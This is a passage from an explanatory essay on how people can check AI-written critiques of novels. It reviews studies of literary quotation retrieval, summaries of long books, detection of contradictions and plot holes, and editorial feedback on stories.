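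### Finding the quotation a scholar used

Literary scholars disagree about what a passage shows, so no judge can say whether it supports a claim as confidently as with a passage from a clinical guideline. Thai and colleagues tested models without settling such disagreements. They removed a quotation from published literary scholarship and asked a model to find it in the quoted book. The model was given up to four sentences of the scholar's argument on each side of the gap and had to rank every passage in the book that was as long as the missing quotation, nearly 4,900 on average.

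Searching for similar words hardly worked. A standard search method ranked the scholar's quotation first only 1.3% of the time, and a model the researchers trained for the task reached 9.4%. In one example, a scholar writes that Elizabeth Bennet enjoys a "fantasy of possession" while visiting Mr Darcy's house. The missing quotation is her thought that she might have been mistress of the place, but the word search chose a line that the scholar paraphrases in the next sentence. A critic that looks for evidence by matching words would make the same mistake.

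The link between a quotation and a claim can depend on one word. Another scholar argues that Elizabeth's mother thinks of marriage as a market, citing her remark that "Jane would have got Mr. Bingley if she could". The evidence is the word "got", which makes Bingley sound like a purchase. Without the scholar's explanation, many evaluators would see only a mother defending her daughter.

To compare people with models, Thai and colleagues hired six people with degrees in English literature to choose between the real quotation and two alternatives in 200 examples from *Pride and Prejudice*. Three experts answered each question, and at least two of them were right 93.5% of the time, while the best model scored 67.5%. But all three experts chose the same option in only 68.5% of the examples, even though the novel is one of the most famous in English and they had only three options. So a disagreement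 between an evaluator and a critic about a quotation doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong.

Three years later, in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Katherine Thai and Mohit Iyyer repeated the test with language models that could read whole books. For each of 292 examples, which Thai or Iyyer had checked by hand, the models read the full text of one of seven classic novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the scholar's quotation 65% of the time, GPT-4.1 and o3 about 51%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 37%. DeepSeek-R1, the best open-weight model, scored 29%.

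Thai and Iyyer conclude that the best model can exceed a human expert, but their evidence is thin. The expert was one of the two researchers, who attempted 40 of the examples with the help of a text search and plot summaries from Wikipedia. The expert found 22 of the 40 quotations and Gemini found 25, a difference that could easily be luck. Gemini was much faster, taking about 45 seconds per example compared with about 12 minutes for the expert.

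The models quoted too much, which matters for critiques because long quotations make the relevant words harder to spot. Despite the limit of five sentences, Gemini's answers were on average three times as long as the scholar's quotation, and GPT-4.1's were almost five times as long. The expert's were about twice as long. The extra length may also have improved the models' scores, since a longer answer is more likely to include the right sentence.

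Second, the models sometimes chose a passage about the right subject that did not support the argument. One scholar complains that Chillingworth, the villain of *The Scarlet Letter*, is a figure from melodrama, and the supporting quotation describes horror twisting across his face "like a snake" when he recognises his wife on the scaffold. Gemini, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a description of his lined face and uneven shoulders. The expert had considered this passage but rejected it because the other was more melodramatic. The models' choice would pass any verbatim check and would probably satisfy a hurried evaluator.

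Other answers that counted as wrong were reasonable. In an example from *Frankenstein*, a scholar discusses how a jury ignores Elizabeth's testimony in defence of Justine, a servant accused of murder. Both Gemini and the expert chose the sentence that describes the public's reaction to the testimony. The scholar had quoted Frankenstein on his own gloomy imagination, to show that he was as inattentive as the jury. Gemini's 65% therefore underestimates how often it found usable evidence. Nobody has counted how many of its alternatives were good.

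There are also reasons to expect lower scores on a new novel. The seven novels are famous, and the models may have seen both the books and the scholarship in training. The researchers removed examples that gave away the answer. They also labelled some quotations that a model could recall without the book, but did not automatically exclude them. All seven books were also shorter than 120,000 words. But published results for this test seem to stop with 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better.

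A bigger difference is that every claim in the test came from a scholar who already had a quotation to support it, so the models never had to report that the book contained no good evidence, as a critic sometimes should. Roig's trap questions suggest that a model could be very good at finding scholars' quotations and still be bad at reporting when good evidence is missing.

### Irony, lies and unreliable narrators

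In fiction, an exact quotation can support a false claim because the speaker doesn't mean it, is lying or is mistaken. An AI critic that took Elizabeth's ironic "charmingly grouped" literally could call her inconsistent for admiring the Bingley sisters on the walk and disliking them everywhere else. The quotation would pass a verbatim check. An AI judge might also accept it if, like the judge in the medical test, it was given the claim and the quotation but none of the surrounding text.

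A narrator can be ironic too. *Pride and Prejudice* opens with the claim that everyone knows a rich single man "must be in want of a wife". A critic could quote this as proof that the novel approves of chasing rich husbands. The next sentence shows that the claim is ironic, because the neighbouring families regard such a man as the property of one of their daughters.

Characters' lies are harder to detect because the passage that exposes them may be far from the ones quoted. Suppose the brother in the novel about the drowned sister tells a magistrate in chapter 9, "I was at the mill all night." In chapter 12, a ferryman remembers seeing him on the bridge that night. A critic quotes both passages and reports that the author has forgotten where the brother was. The passages do contradict each other, but only because the brother lied, as he admits in chapter 20. Reading all of chapters 9 and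 12 might not reveal the lie, but the evaluator could still suspect one by asking who is speaking and whether he has a reason to lie to a magistrate.

An unreliable narrator's false statement may never be corrected in the text. Suppose the brother tells the story himself and writes, "I never envied my sister." The critic quotes this and objects that he has no motive for burning her letters in chapter 14. But the brother spends the first thirteen chapters listing everything their father gave to her and not to him. Most readers would conclude that he envied her, although no sentence in the book says so. An evaluator who looked up the quotation would find that the critic had reported it accurately.

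Language models have trouble with such narrators. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) tested six models on first-person accounts that experts had labelled. The researchers gave the models examples and trained them on passages from fiction, but still concluded that the task was very difficult. The test passages were short, so the models had few clues. A critic that reads the whole novel has more evidence about the brother, but must connect thirteen chapters of small complaints with one denial.

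An evaluator can also be too generous. Almost any contradiction in a first-person novel could be a deliberate sign that the narrator is unreliable, and an author who has made real mistakes has good reason to claim they were deliberate. A fair test is whether the book lets readers discover the truth, such as through a confession, another witness or a pattern in what the narrator leaves out. If the brother's eyes are blue in chapter 2 and brown in chapter 30, and nothing else in the novel depends on their colour, the change is probably a mistake.

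Critics could make all these cases easier to check by stating who says each quoted line and to whom. An evaluator who reads "The brother tells the magistrate that he was at the mill" can see that the brother may be lying, which is harder to see from the quotation alone. Software could require this label for every quotation, just as it requires a locator. The label would help less with irony, because a critic that takes Elizabeth's remark literally can name the speaker correctly and still misunderstand her.

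## What can no single passage show, and can a summary show it?

Naming the speaker makes a quotation easier to judge, but some criticisms can't be supported by a quotation. A critic can't quote one sentence to show that a novel is slow or that a character's motive is missing.

### The evidence each criticism needs

Five criticisms of the drowned sister novel show how much the necessary evidence can vary:

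| Criticism | Evidence needed | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is clumsy." | One line | The line |
| "The brother's eyes are blue in chapter 2 and brown in chapter 30." | Two passages | Both passages, and anything that could explain the change |
| "Too many chapters end with a slammed door." | Many passages | A count, and some of the chapter endings |
| "The middle of the book is slow." | The whole book | A summary or a table of chapters, and a few of the chapters |
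| "The sister never gets a reason for faking her death." | An absence | A list of the scenes where the reason could have appeared |

A critic that quotes three passages in which a door slams has shown only that those three passages exist. It could probably find three examples of almost any fault in a book of 8,000 sentences. To show that the writer has a habit, it needs a count, such as "26 of the 40 chapters end with a slammed door". Software can collect the last sentence of every chapter, and an evaluator could read all 40 sentences in a little over two minutes.

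Even people who know a book well have trouble choosing evidence for broad claims. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) paid readers to check AI-written summaries of novels and back their answers with quotations. One reader could have used 20 or 30 quotations for some of the more general claims. Another wrote that for claims about style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

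Many of the most useful criticisms concern the whole story. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (Liu, Bahja and Lee, 2026) presents a collection of 263,911 stories with AI-written reviews. Each review scores and comments on 14 criteria, including pacing, the ending, character development and clichés. The reviewer models had to name strengths and priorities for revision, and to base every judgement on particular scenes or passages. A single line can show a cliché, but most of the other criteria apply to the story as a whole. The stories were 4,000 to 8,000 words long, so an evaluator who doubted a review could read the full story in half an hour or less.

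For pacing, Liu and colleagues told the reviewer models to list the scenes that speed up or slow down time and argue whether each one works. For a novel, the list could be a table with a row for each chapter, giving its length, how much time passes in the story and what changes. Suppose chapters 10 to 18 take up 27,000 words, and the brother ends them knowing and wanting exactly what he did at the start. That is good evidence that the middle is slow, and an evaluator can check any row by reading one chapter. But the table can't show that the chapters are dull, because a chapter in which nothing happens may be the funniest in the book. To judge that, the evaluator has to read one or two of them.

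If the critic calls an ending unearned, it has to show what happens at the end and that earlier chapters didn't prepare for it. For example, if a brother forgives his sister on the last page, the evidence would be the forgiveness scene and a list of the earlier scenes in which his feelings about her could have changed.

### When something is missing

If the critic is right that the sister has no reason for faking her death, the book has no passage about her reason for the critic to quote. The evaluator can't confirm the claim by looking up a passage, but could refute it by finding one that gives her reason.

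A list of scenes can replace the missing quotation. Suppose the sister appears in nine scenes and other characters discuss her in fourteen more. The critic lists all 23 with locators and notes what each one reveals about her. If the scenes average 500 words, an evaluator could read five of them in ten minutes or all of them in about 45. The list also makes the claim more precise, because an evaluator can finish checking "no reason in these 23 scenes."

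The list can still leave out the scene that matters. In chapter 6, the miller might buy a ring and joke with the father about the wedding, without either man naming the bride. A careful reader would conclude that the sister ran away from a forced marriage, but a search for her name would miss the scene. An evaluator should also read a few scenes outside the list, or ask a second model to find the scene most likely to show a motive.

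Language models have also had trouble noticing that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Scores, out of 100, fell if a model overlooked missing lines or listed lines that were still there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 87 on poems, 95 on numbers and 31 on code.

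Three models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. They scored about 99 at finding lines about Harry Potter that Fu and colleagues had inserted into the poems, but only between 30 and 74 at finding lines the researchers had removed. Scores also tended to be lower when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for an AI critic that has to notice one missing motive in a whole novel.

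Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to others in the text. A deleted line, unlike an added one, leaves no words for the model to relate to. When they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67 to 83, and GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 36 to 52. This supports the explanation only moderately, because the markers also showed where the deletions were.

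The test is easier than a critic's task in one important way, because the models had a complete version to compare with, while a critic has no version of the novel in which the sister explains herself. A simple program could have found every deletion in the test. Fu and colleagues warn that a perfect score would not show that a model can notice missing reasoning or evidence. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score much higher.

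A form based on these markers might help critics, though nobody seems to have tested one on novels. Before reading, the critic would receive questions such as "Why does each main character make their most important decision?", with a space for a locator after each answer. An empty space would serve as the "missing line" marker. The form would help only with absences that its designer had thought of.

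A model asked for a long list can get stuck repeating itself. Liu and colleagues trained three small models to write out their reasoning before each review, and 9% to 14% of attempts never produced a complete review. In 89% of these failures, the model got stuck repeating itself, in one case writing much the same list item 258 times. About 96% of these loops occurred on three criteria that called for lists, most often pacing. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so a stronger critic may not have this problem. Asking the critic about one scene at a time could also prevent it.

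### Summaries that lead back to the chapters

A critic can support a claim about the whole book with a summary if the evaluator can check that summary. Wu and colleagues' method of summarising summaries allows this, provided that software links each summary to the text it was made from.

Suppose each of the 40 chapters has a 300-word summary, each group of eight chapters has another, and the whole book has one more. An evaluator who doubts a sentence in the book summary can read the summary of the relevant eight chapters, then the chapter's summary, and then the chapter itself. Each summary takes about a minute to read, and the chapter takes 12. Reading all 40 chapter summaries would take about 46 minutes, a tenth of the time needed to read the novel.

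Wu and colleagues' model wrote each summary with access to the earlier summaries, but to nothing from later in the book. A summary of chapter 3 written this way would probably report the drowning as a fact, since the model would not have reached the truth in chapter 22. A later merge might correct the mistake, but an evaluator who followed a link down to the chapter 3 summary would still find it. Wu and colleagues give mystery novels as an example of books where an early detail turns out to matter only later.

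Errors also build up as the summaries are merged. Labelers gave summaries of whole books significantly lower ratings than summaries from any single step. If a chapter summary contains an error and the summary built from it repeats that error, comparing the two summaries would not catch it.

More recent models also make mistakes when they merge texts. Liu and colleagues had one model combine the comments of two AI reviewers. An AI judge then checked 700 comments of each kind against the stories. It rated 91% of one reviewer's comments and 83% of the other's as faithful, but only 73% of the merged ones. No human checked these ratings, but they are still a good reason to link every sentence at the top directly to the chapters it describes, so that the evaluator can skip the summaries in between.

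Some patterns are lost when the chapters are summarized, before the summaries are merged. Wu and colleagues describe signs of growing love or resentment that are each too minor for a chapter summary but together form a main theme of the book. The brother's envy of his sister could be lost this way, because each complaint about their father's gifts takes up a sentence or two. The 13 chapter summaries could all be accurate without mentioning his envy.

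A critic could instead read the chapters with a question in mind, such as "What does the brother say about his father's gifts?" This would catch the small complaints, but it may also lead the critic to see envy everywhere. A general summary written before the critic has formed an opinion is less likely to have this bias. An evaluator could use both, checking the general summary for what else happens in the chapters where the critic found its evidence.

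### What readers found in summaries of new novels

Kim and colleagues checked five models' summaries of 26 novels averaging roughly 90,000 words. The novels came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. To avoid paying anyone to read a book, they hired 14 people who had already read one or more of the novels for pleasure. Each model summarised each novel in sections and merged the results. GPT-4 then split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims.

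The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and commented on each summary as a whole. Each book took about 11 hours and cost $200, for a total of $5,200. The readers already knew the story and could search the text, but they still averaged more than five minutes per claim, including the written comments.

| Model | Claims that readers marked faithful | Summaries criticised for omissions | Summaries criticised for wrong order of events |
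|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 81% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 85% | 50% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 65% | 62% |

These models are now old, so the results are useful mainly for the kinds of error they show. Even the most accurate model left out something important in about half of its summaries. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much space to the end of the book. Such a summary would be poor evidence about pacing, because it could make a well-proportioned novel look as if little happened until the last few chapters.

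Kim and colleagues examined 205 of the false claims. Of these, 39% were about a character's situation or a relationship, and 32% were about events. The book directly contradicted 37% of them. For 50%, the reader had to reason indirectly, which they describe as combining several pieces of evidence. For example, one false claim was that a character called Dean stirred up tension with a palace servant. The reader replied that the scene showed only one character being protective of another, and that nothing in the book implied tension.

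Another summary claimed that a mother confronts a woman who has sold her daughter's manuscript. The reader replied that she never does. The reader was surely right, but could not quote a line to prove it, just as a critic cannot quote a line to prove that a motive is missing.

Kim and colleagues also asked AI models to check 723 of the claims, from seven of the books. In one version, the model saw the quotations that the human readers had chosen as evidence. The scores work the same way as those for missing lines.

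| What the AI checker saw | Checker | Score on true claims | Score on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | GPT-4 Turbo | 31 | 17 |
| Quotations chosen by the readers | GPT-4 Turbo | 68 | 26 |
| Five passages found by a word search | GPT-4 Turbo | 78 | 25 |
| The whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 93 | 39 |
| The whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 96 | 58 |

The readers' quotations were relevant but often short and hard to understand out of context. GPT-4 Turbo did better on true claims when given five longer passages found by a simple word search, and better still with the whole book. An evaluator who sees only a critic's quotations is in a similar position to the model in the second row, although a person may be better at guessing the context. Only 69 of the claims were false, so small differences in the last column mean little.

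There is less evidence on how faithful newer models are to whole novels. In *ChangJuan* (Yang, Wang and Jin, 2026), three students checked AI-written summaries of ten popular Chinese novels they had read in the previous three months, and judged 93.8% of the sentences faithful. This figure is not directly comparable with Claude 3 Opus's 91%, because a sentence can contain several claims and the model may already have known popular books. If the same rate held for forty chapter summaries of 15 sentences each, about 37 of the 600 sentences would contain an error.

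Tests on famous books may overstate how well models would summarise a new manuscript. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 25 well-known books, both from the full text and from memory. AI judges usually preferred the summaries based on the text. But for a few books, including *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the ones from memory often did better.

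A summary can be well written and still inaccurate. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), annotators rated human summaries above those of five models for faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. But they rated summaries by GPT and Claude models slightly above the human ones for coherence. The comparison was not specific to novels, but an evaluator of a novel could easily make the mistake of trusting the smoother summary.

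Summaries of the same book can also differ greatly. *Attention Flows* (2026) collected 5,400 summaries written by nine models for 150 novels and found that they overlapped little with the Wikipedia summaries. An evaluator therefore shouldn't conclude that a scene is missing from a book just because a summary doesn't mention it.

### Can a model judge a novel from its summary?

If summaries leave out so much, a critic that reads only a summary might be expected to judge badly. Yang and Jin tested this on 150 of their 600 novels by comparing models' scores with readers' average ratings. They tried four methods:

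- The model reads the whole book at once and scores it.
- The model scores each chapter separately, with a summary of the story so far, and software averages the scores.
- The model writes a review after the first chapter and revises it after each later one.
- The model scores the book from a plot summary, notes on the characters and a few excerpts.

Yang, Wang and Jin later ran similar tests on 90 recent Chinese novels with ratings from the review site Douban. Both studies measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of books that the model and the readers rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table shows tau multiplied by 100, so random scores would get about 0 and perfect agreement would get 100.

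| Method | English novels | Chinese novels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole book at once | 5.5 (GPT-4o) | |
| Each chapter or section separately | 15.2 (GPT-4o) | 43.7 (GPT-5) |
| One review, revised after each chapter | 10.9 (GPT-4o) | |
| Summary and excerpts | 13.4 (GPT-4o) | 45.6 (GPT-5) |
| Summary and excerpts, small model trained on reader reviews | 27.7 (NovelCritique) | 34.1 (CLEM) |
| Title and short description only | | 20.9 (GPT-5) |

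GPT-4o and GPT-5 each did about as well with a summary as with every chapter. Using a summary also takes less computation, because the model can reuse it each time it scores the book. Reuse matters because scores vary between attempts, and both studies averaged five. GPT-4o did worst when it read the whole book at once, though Yang and Jin could test that only on the shorter books.

Ignoring ties, a tau of 13.4 means that the model and the readers agreed on about 57% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is 64% for NovelCritique and 73% for GPT-5 with summaries. Better models explain only part of the improvement between the two studies. GPT-4o scored 40.1 on the Chinese novels, three times its score on the English ones, so the choice of books or the design of the summaries must have made a large difference.

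Yang and colleagues put more detail into their summaries. They divided each book into sections, summarised each section in detail, and compressed the results to about 4,000 tokens. They also added three excerpts, from the beginning, middle and end, chosen to show the author's style. GPT-5 scored 45.6 with these summaries, 43.2 with shorter ones built up chapter by chapter, and 46.7 when the section summaries were left uncompressed.

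These results make summaries look more useful for scoring a novel than for supporting a particular criticism. Given only the title and a short description, GPT-5 reached 20.9, agreeing with readers on about 60% of pairs. It may have remembered the books or guessed from the genre and premise, so a good score isn't evidence that the critic has read closely. Yang and Jin also found that summaries by a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, worked about as well as GPT-4o's. If the cheaper summaries contained more mistakes, those mistakes hardly affected the scores, but any one of them could make a specific criticism wrong.

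The reviews were weakest on plot. Yang and colleagues found that models tended to retell the plot and describe the characters instead of judging them. GPT-5's plot scores had a tau of only 15.9 with readers' overall ratings, compared with 36.3 for its theme scores. Criticisms of pacing and endings are mostly about plot, so they may also be unreliable.

Two critics can even give contradictory reasons for similar scores. Yang and colleagues print reviews of *When Fire Rolls Across the Sky*, which readers rated 7.7 out of 10. GPT-5 gave it 8.0 and praised the careful preparation for its twists. CLEM gave it 7.2 and complained that some developments were too abrupt, including the revelation of one character's connection to another, Copper Hammer. Both scores are close to the readers' average, but an author revising the book would get opposite advice. Some twists could be well prepared and others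 abrupt, but neither model quotes a line or names a chapter that would help an evaluator decide.

Readers' average ratings can't settle such a dispute, because they combine the opinions of people who liked and disliked different things. A book might get 7.7 because everyone finds it fairly good, or because half its readers love the twists and the other half hate them.

Training on readers' reviews can also teach a model to make complaints it cannot check. NovelCritique was trained on 176,000 reviews of 450 novels. These did not include *Remedial Magic*, a fantasy novel that readers rated 2.9 out of 5. In its review of that book, NovelCritique wrote that the story "felt overly long and repetitive" and spent too much time on the characters' daily lives. Many readers may have felt the same, but NovelCritique had been given only a summary, notes on the characters and some excerpts. An evaluator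 could not expect it to identify the repetitive chapters reliably without first giving it the book.

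## Do these critiques find the real faults in a story?

A critic can mislead an evaluator by reporting faults that a story doesn't have or by missing real ones. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the critic reports. An evaluator can estimate precision by checking some of the critic's claims. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the story's faults, which nobody has for a new novel.

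Researchers get around this problem by planting faults in stories and counting how many a model finds. They mostly plant contradictions, which are much easier to add to a story than a slow middle or a weak motive. Most of the stories are also shorter than 10,000 words.

### A checker that quotes both passages

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, built a critic called ConStory-Checker that looks only for inconsistencies. They used it to compare how consistently different language models write, with 2,000 prompts that mostly asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. The checker works in four stages:

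1. An AI model, o4-mini, reads the story with five different prompts and copies out passages that might conflict with others. The prompts cover timeline and plot, characters, the story's world, factual details, and narration and style.
2. The model compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair as consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction, it records the quotations, its reasoning and one of 19 types of error.
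4. The results go into a report in a standard format, which gives the position of each quotation down to the character.

One report quotes paragraph 6, where Dorian has "blue eyes," and paragraph 17, where he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes." An evaluator can look up both lines in seconds.

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had an AI model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, 200 in each of the five categories. The checker reported 622 errors, 550 of which matched planted ones. Two professional web novelists searched the same stories. The table gives percentages and averages the two writers' results.

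| Kind of error | Checker's precision | Checker's recall | Writers' recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 96.0 | 60.5 | 24.2 |
| Factual details | 84.5 | 62.5 | 6.8 |
| Narration and style | 92.1 | 35.0 | 9.0 |
| Timeline and plot | 81.6 | 60.0 | 20.3 |
| World and setting | 91.2 | 57.0 | 9.0 |
| All | 88.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues give the writers' recall as 17.1%, which may be the better writer's score. By either figure, the checker found more than three times as many errors as the writers did.

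This is a poor comparison with careful readers, though. The writers received $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days. If the stories averaged 5,424 words, like the same model's other stories for the benchmark, reading them at Brysbaert's average speed would take about 70 hours. Two ten-hour days would leave six minutes per story, and the writers also had to copy out both quotations and explain each error. They reported about one error per story, though each contained five. They caught only 7% of the planted errors in details such as names, numbers and eye colours, so they were probably skimming. Their results may show how well a hurried first reader at a publishing house would do, but not an editor with time to look for mistakes.

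The planted errors may also have been easier for the checker to find than a human novelist's mistakes, which don't necessarily fit set categories. An AI model wrote the planted errors to fit the same five categories that the checker's prompts describe.

The checker's 88% precision could be too low or too high. In the test stories, 72 of its reports (0.36 per story) matched no planted error. In ordinary stories by the same model, it reported only 0.27 errors per story in total. If the 72 reports were real mistakes that the model made by accident, the checker's precision was better than 88%. But if they were false alarms, a similar rate of false alarms could account for everything the checker reported in the ordinary stories. A finished novel is probably more like those ordinary stories than like a story with five planted errors, so false alarms could make up a much larger share of the reports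 on a novel.

Li and colleagues also print five of the checker's reports as representative examples, and three of them look doubtful from the quotations alone. In one, the narrator lives beneath the ruins of an opera house and describes a night when it was "alive with anticipation". The checker flagged this as a contradiction, but the opera house could have fallen into ruin after that night. In another, a narrator who started hitchhiking "a full decade before the millennium turned" later says it has been "about six years". The checker treated the first phrase as ten years of hitchhiking, but it only dates the start to about 1990, so the two lines are consistent if the conversation took place around 1996. In the third, the checker flagged a switch between first and third person, but the supposed third-person line only describes a cabin and another character's grief, which a first-person narrator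 can do.

An evaluator could question all three reports without opening the stories, which is a good argument for making a critic quote both passages.

The distance between contradictory passages is another reason to be cautious about novels. Li and colleagues give positions for seven types of error. Of these, contradictions about geography had the widest average gap between the two passages, at 31% of the story, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. The two passages about the drowned sister are 28 chapters, or about 84,000 words, apart.

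### Plot holes in short stories

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, people checked every planted fault before it counted. AI models divided a short story into three acts and listed facts from the first act. They chose a fact of moderate importance, rewrote the story as if that fact were false, and joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In one story, a farmer called Old Man Eckert never talks about his own affairs. In the altered text, after he disappears, the whole community trades theories based on personal stories he had told them.

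At least three people judged each planted contradiction in the main set, and they accepted only about 70% of the stories. Li and colleagues counted all 1,000 of their planted errors as real. If careful readers would have rejected a similar share of those errors, the checker's precision and recall figures are only rough estimates.

The main FlawedFictions set has 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words. A model had to decide whether each story contained a continuity error. If it reported one, it also had to name the faulty sentences and the sentences they contradicted, getting at least one of each right. A second set has 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words, which is still shorter than many chapters in novels.

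The published scores imply the following approximate precision and recall, if a report counts as correct only when it names the right lines:

| Model | Precision, short stories | Recall, short stories | Precision, longer stories | Recall, longer stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 56% | 72% | 30% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 64% | 23% | 33% |
| o1, medium effort | 73% | 32% | 31% | 12% |
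| GPT-4o, with written reasoning | 53% | 33% | 24% | 21% |

Precision fell by about half between the set of shorter stories and the set of longer ones, which were less than four times as long. The sets differ in more than length, since the longer stories are all fairy tales. But within the shorter set, 13 of 14 models did slightly worse as stories got longer. One reason may be that longer stories have many more pairs of sentences that could contradict each other. At 15 words per sentence, a 731-word story has about 1,200 pairs, while a novel of 8,000 sentences has about 32 million.

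The true precision may be a little higher than in the table, because the original stories have flaws too. When people checked 37 errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reported in unaltered stories, they accepted 8 as real. The researchers dropped such stories from the scores, but the altered stories may still contain flaws that nobody planted. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

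Asking for both passages exposed a lot of guessing that a yes-or-no answer would have hidden. Among the longer stories, o3-mini with high reasoning effort reported an error in 84% of the flawed ones but named the right lines in only 6% of them. It also reported errors in most of the unflawed ones.

The researchers also tried having a second model reject weak reports. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this raised precision on the short stories from about 56% to 66% but lowered recall from 64% to 51%. On the longer stories, precision rose from 23% to 37%, while recall fell only slightly, from 33% to 30%. A second check therefore seems worth trying, especially on long texts, though most of the remaining reports on the longer stories were still wrong.

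Human readers did well on the short stories. Nine English students read a sample of 50 and detected a problem in 64% of the flawed ones. When they reported an error, the story was flawed 84% of the time. They were paid $5 per story for an estimated 15 minutes of work, plus a bonus for accuracy. The students didn't have to identify the right lines to be scored correct, so their results are not directly comparable with the web novelists'. Still, the gap suggests that readers with more time and better pay would have done much better against ConStory-Checker.

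A critic that reads only a summary may find plot holes that are not in the book. In one fairy tale, a dragon falls into a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon seemed to chase the prince while asleep. An AI model used to detect continuity errors reported them in 31% of the original tales and in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, which had the lowest rate of any model's summaries. The detector also made mistakes, so the increase is more informative than either figure.

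### Contradictions that the author intended

Li and colleagues acknowledge that some contradictions serve a purpose, such as setting up a surprise ending or delaying information, and that their checker doesn't distinguish these from errors. It would probably report the drowned sister's letter as a mistake.

The checker's prompts make this problem worse. One gives an example of a "memory contradiction" in which a character says he has never seen a woman, although an earlier chapter shows that he has. In a novel, he may well be lying. Another prompt's example of a tonal error is a man slipping on a banana peel at a solemn funeral, which could be a mistake or a deliberate joke, depending on the book. The 88% precision doesn't show how the checker would treat such scenes, because it comes from stories in which a model had planted errors.

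*Finding Flawed Fictions* includes a more direct test, in which GPT-4o added passages to the flawed stories to explain away the contradictions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then had to tell these repaired stories from the flawed ones. Both scored much lower than when they had to tell the original stories from the flawed ones. The flawed stories were the same each time, so the drop must have come mainly from the models reporting errors in the repaired stories. However, no human checked the repairs, and some may not have resolved the contradictions.

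Models also misread characters who were hiding something, sometimes treating a bluff or a deceitful character's show of kindness as a continuity error. They also objected to magic in fairy tales and lost track of which characters were alive. Human readers rarely made such reasoning mistakes and mostly erred by overlooking details.

An evaluator who had read the book could let the model find pairs of conflicting passages, then recall whether anything explained them. An evaluator who hasn't read it needs the critic to search for an explanation too. Before reporting a contradiction, the critic could be required to quote the passage that comes closest to resolving it, even if it finds that passage unconvincing. For the drowned sister, a good search would find chapter 22. If the search missed it, the evaluator would at least see what the critic had considered.

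### Finding the biggest problem

A critique can be correct but nearly useless to an author if it lists small faults and misses the one that ruins the book. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, measured this with 326 very short stories, such as fables and five-sentence anecdotes. They damaged each story in three ways: deleting a sentence, swapping two neighbouring sentences, and translating the story into German and back ten times. Eight models then gave feedback on the original and damaged versions.

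Three people rated each of 1,920 pieces of feedback. GPT-4's suggestions averaged 94 out of 100 for being specific to the story and 83 for being correct. They averaged 76 for addressing what the rater considered the biggest problem, and 59 for addressing the planted damage. The other models showed the same general pattern, and some scored much lower. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

The raters often disagreed about the biggest problem. Their agreement was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 on whether feedback was specific. If people often disagree about the main fault of a five-sentence story, an evaluator shouldn't expect a single right answer for a novel.

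The models had particular trouble noticing deleted sentences. They called 21% of the stories with a missing sentence perfect, compared with 23% of the undamaged stories. AbsenceBench found a similar weakness.

The prompt made a large difference to whether feedback addressed a story's biggest problem. When Rashkin and colleagues told models that a story had one problem and asked them to find it, the feedback scored 44 on this measure. Bulleted lists scored 68, or 72 when the prompt also listed kinds of problem to look for. Lists have an advantage because only one item has to address the main problem. Asking for a list may still be better than asking for a single fault, as long as someone then decides which items matter.

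Models also tended to make worse suggestions when there was less to criticise. On average across all eight models, suggestions scored 63 for correctness on undamaged stories and 77 on stories damaged by repeated translation. A critic that has to produce ten criticisms of a good novel may similarly fill the list with poor ones.

### Editorial notes on 100-page stories

The longest stories in this group of studies are about half the length of a novel. *From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) tested a story-writing system called Magnet against three other methods. Each method wrote five stories of about 20 pages (10,000 to 15,000 words) and five of about 100 pages (50,000 to 60,000 words). Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini then acted as editors, writing notes on each story as a whole, on five random sections and on five random sentences.

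The researchers checked 160 notes from each model, half of them on the longer stories. They agreed with a note only if they found that the story had the fault and that the model's reasoning was sensible. They agreed with 136 of Haiku's notes (85%) and 132 of GPT-5.4 mini's (82.5%). They also agreed with 80 of 96 judgements behind the models' scores.

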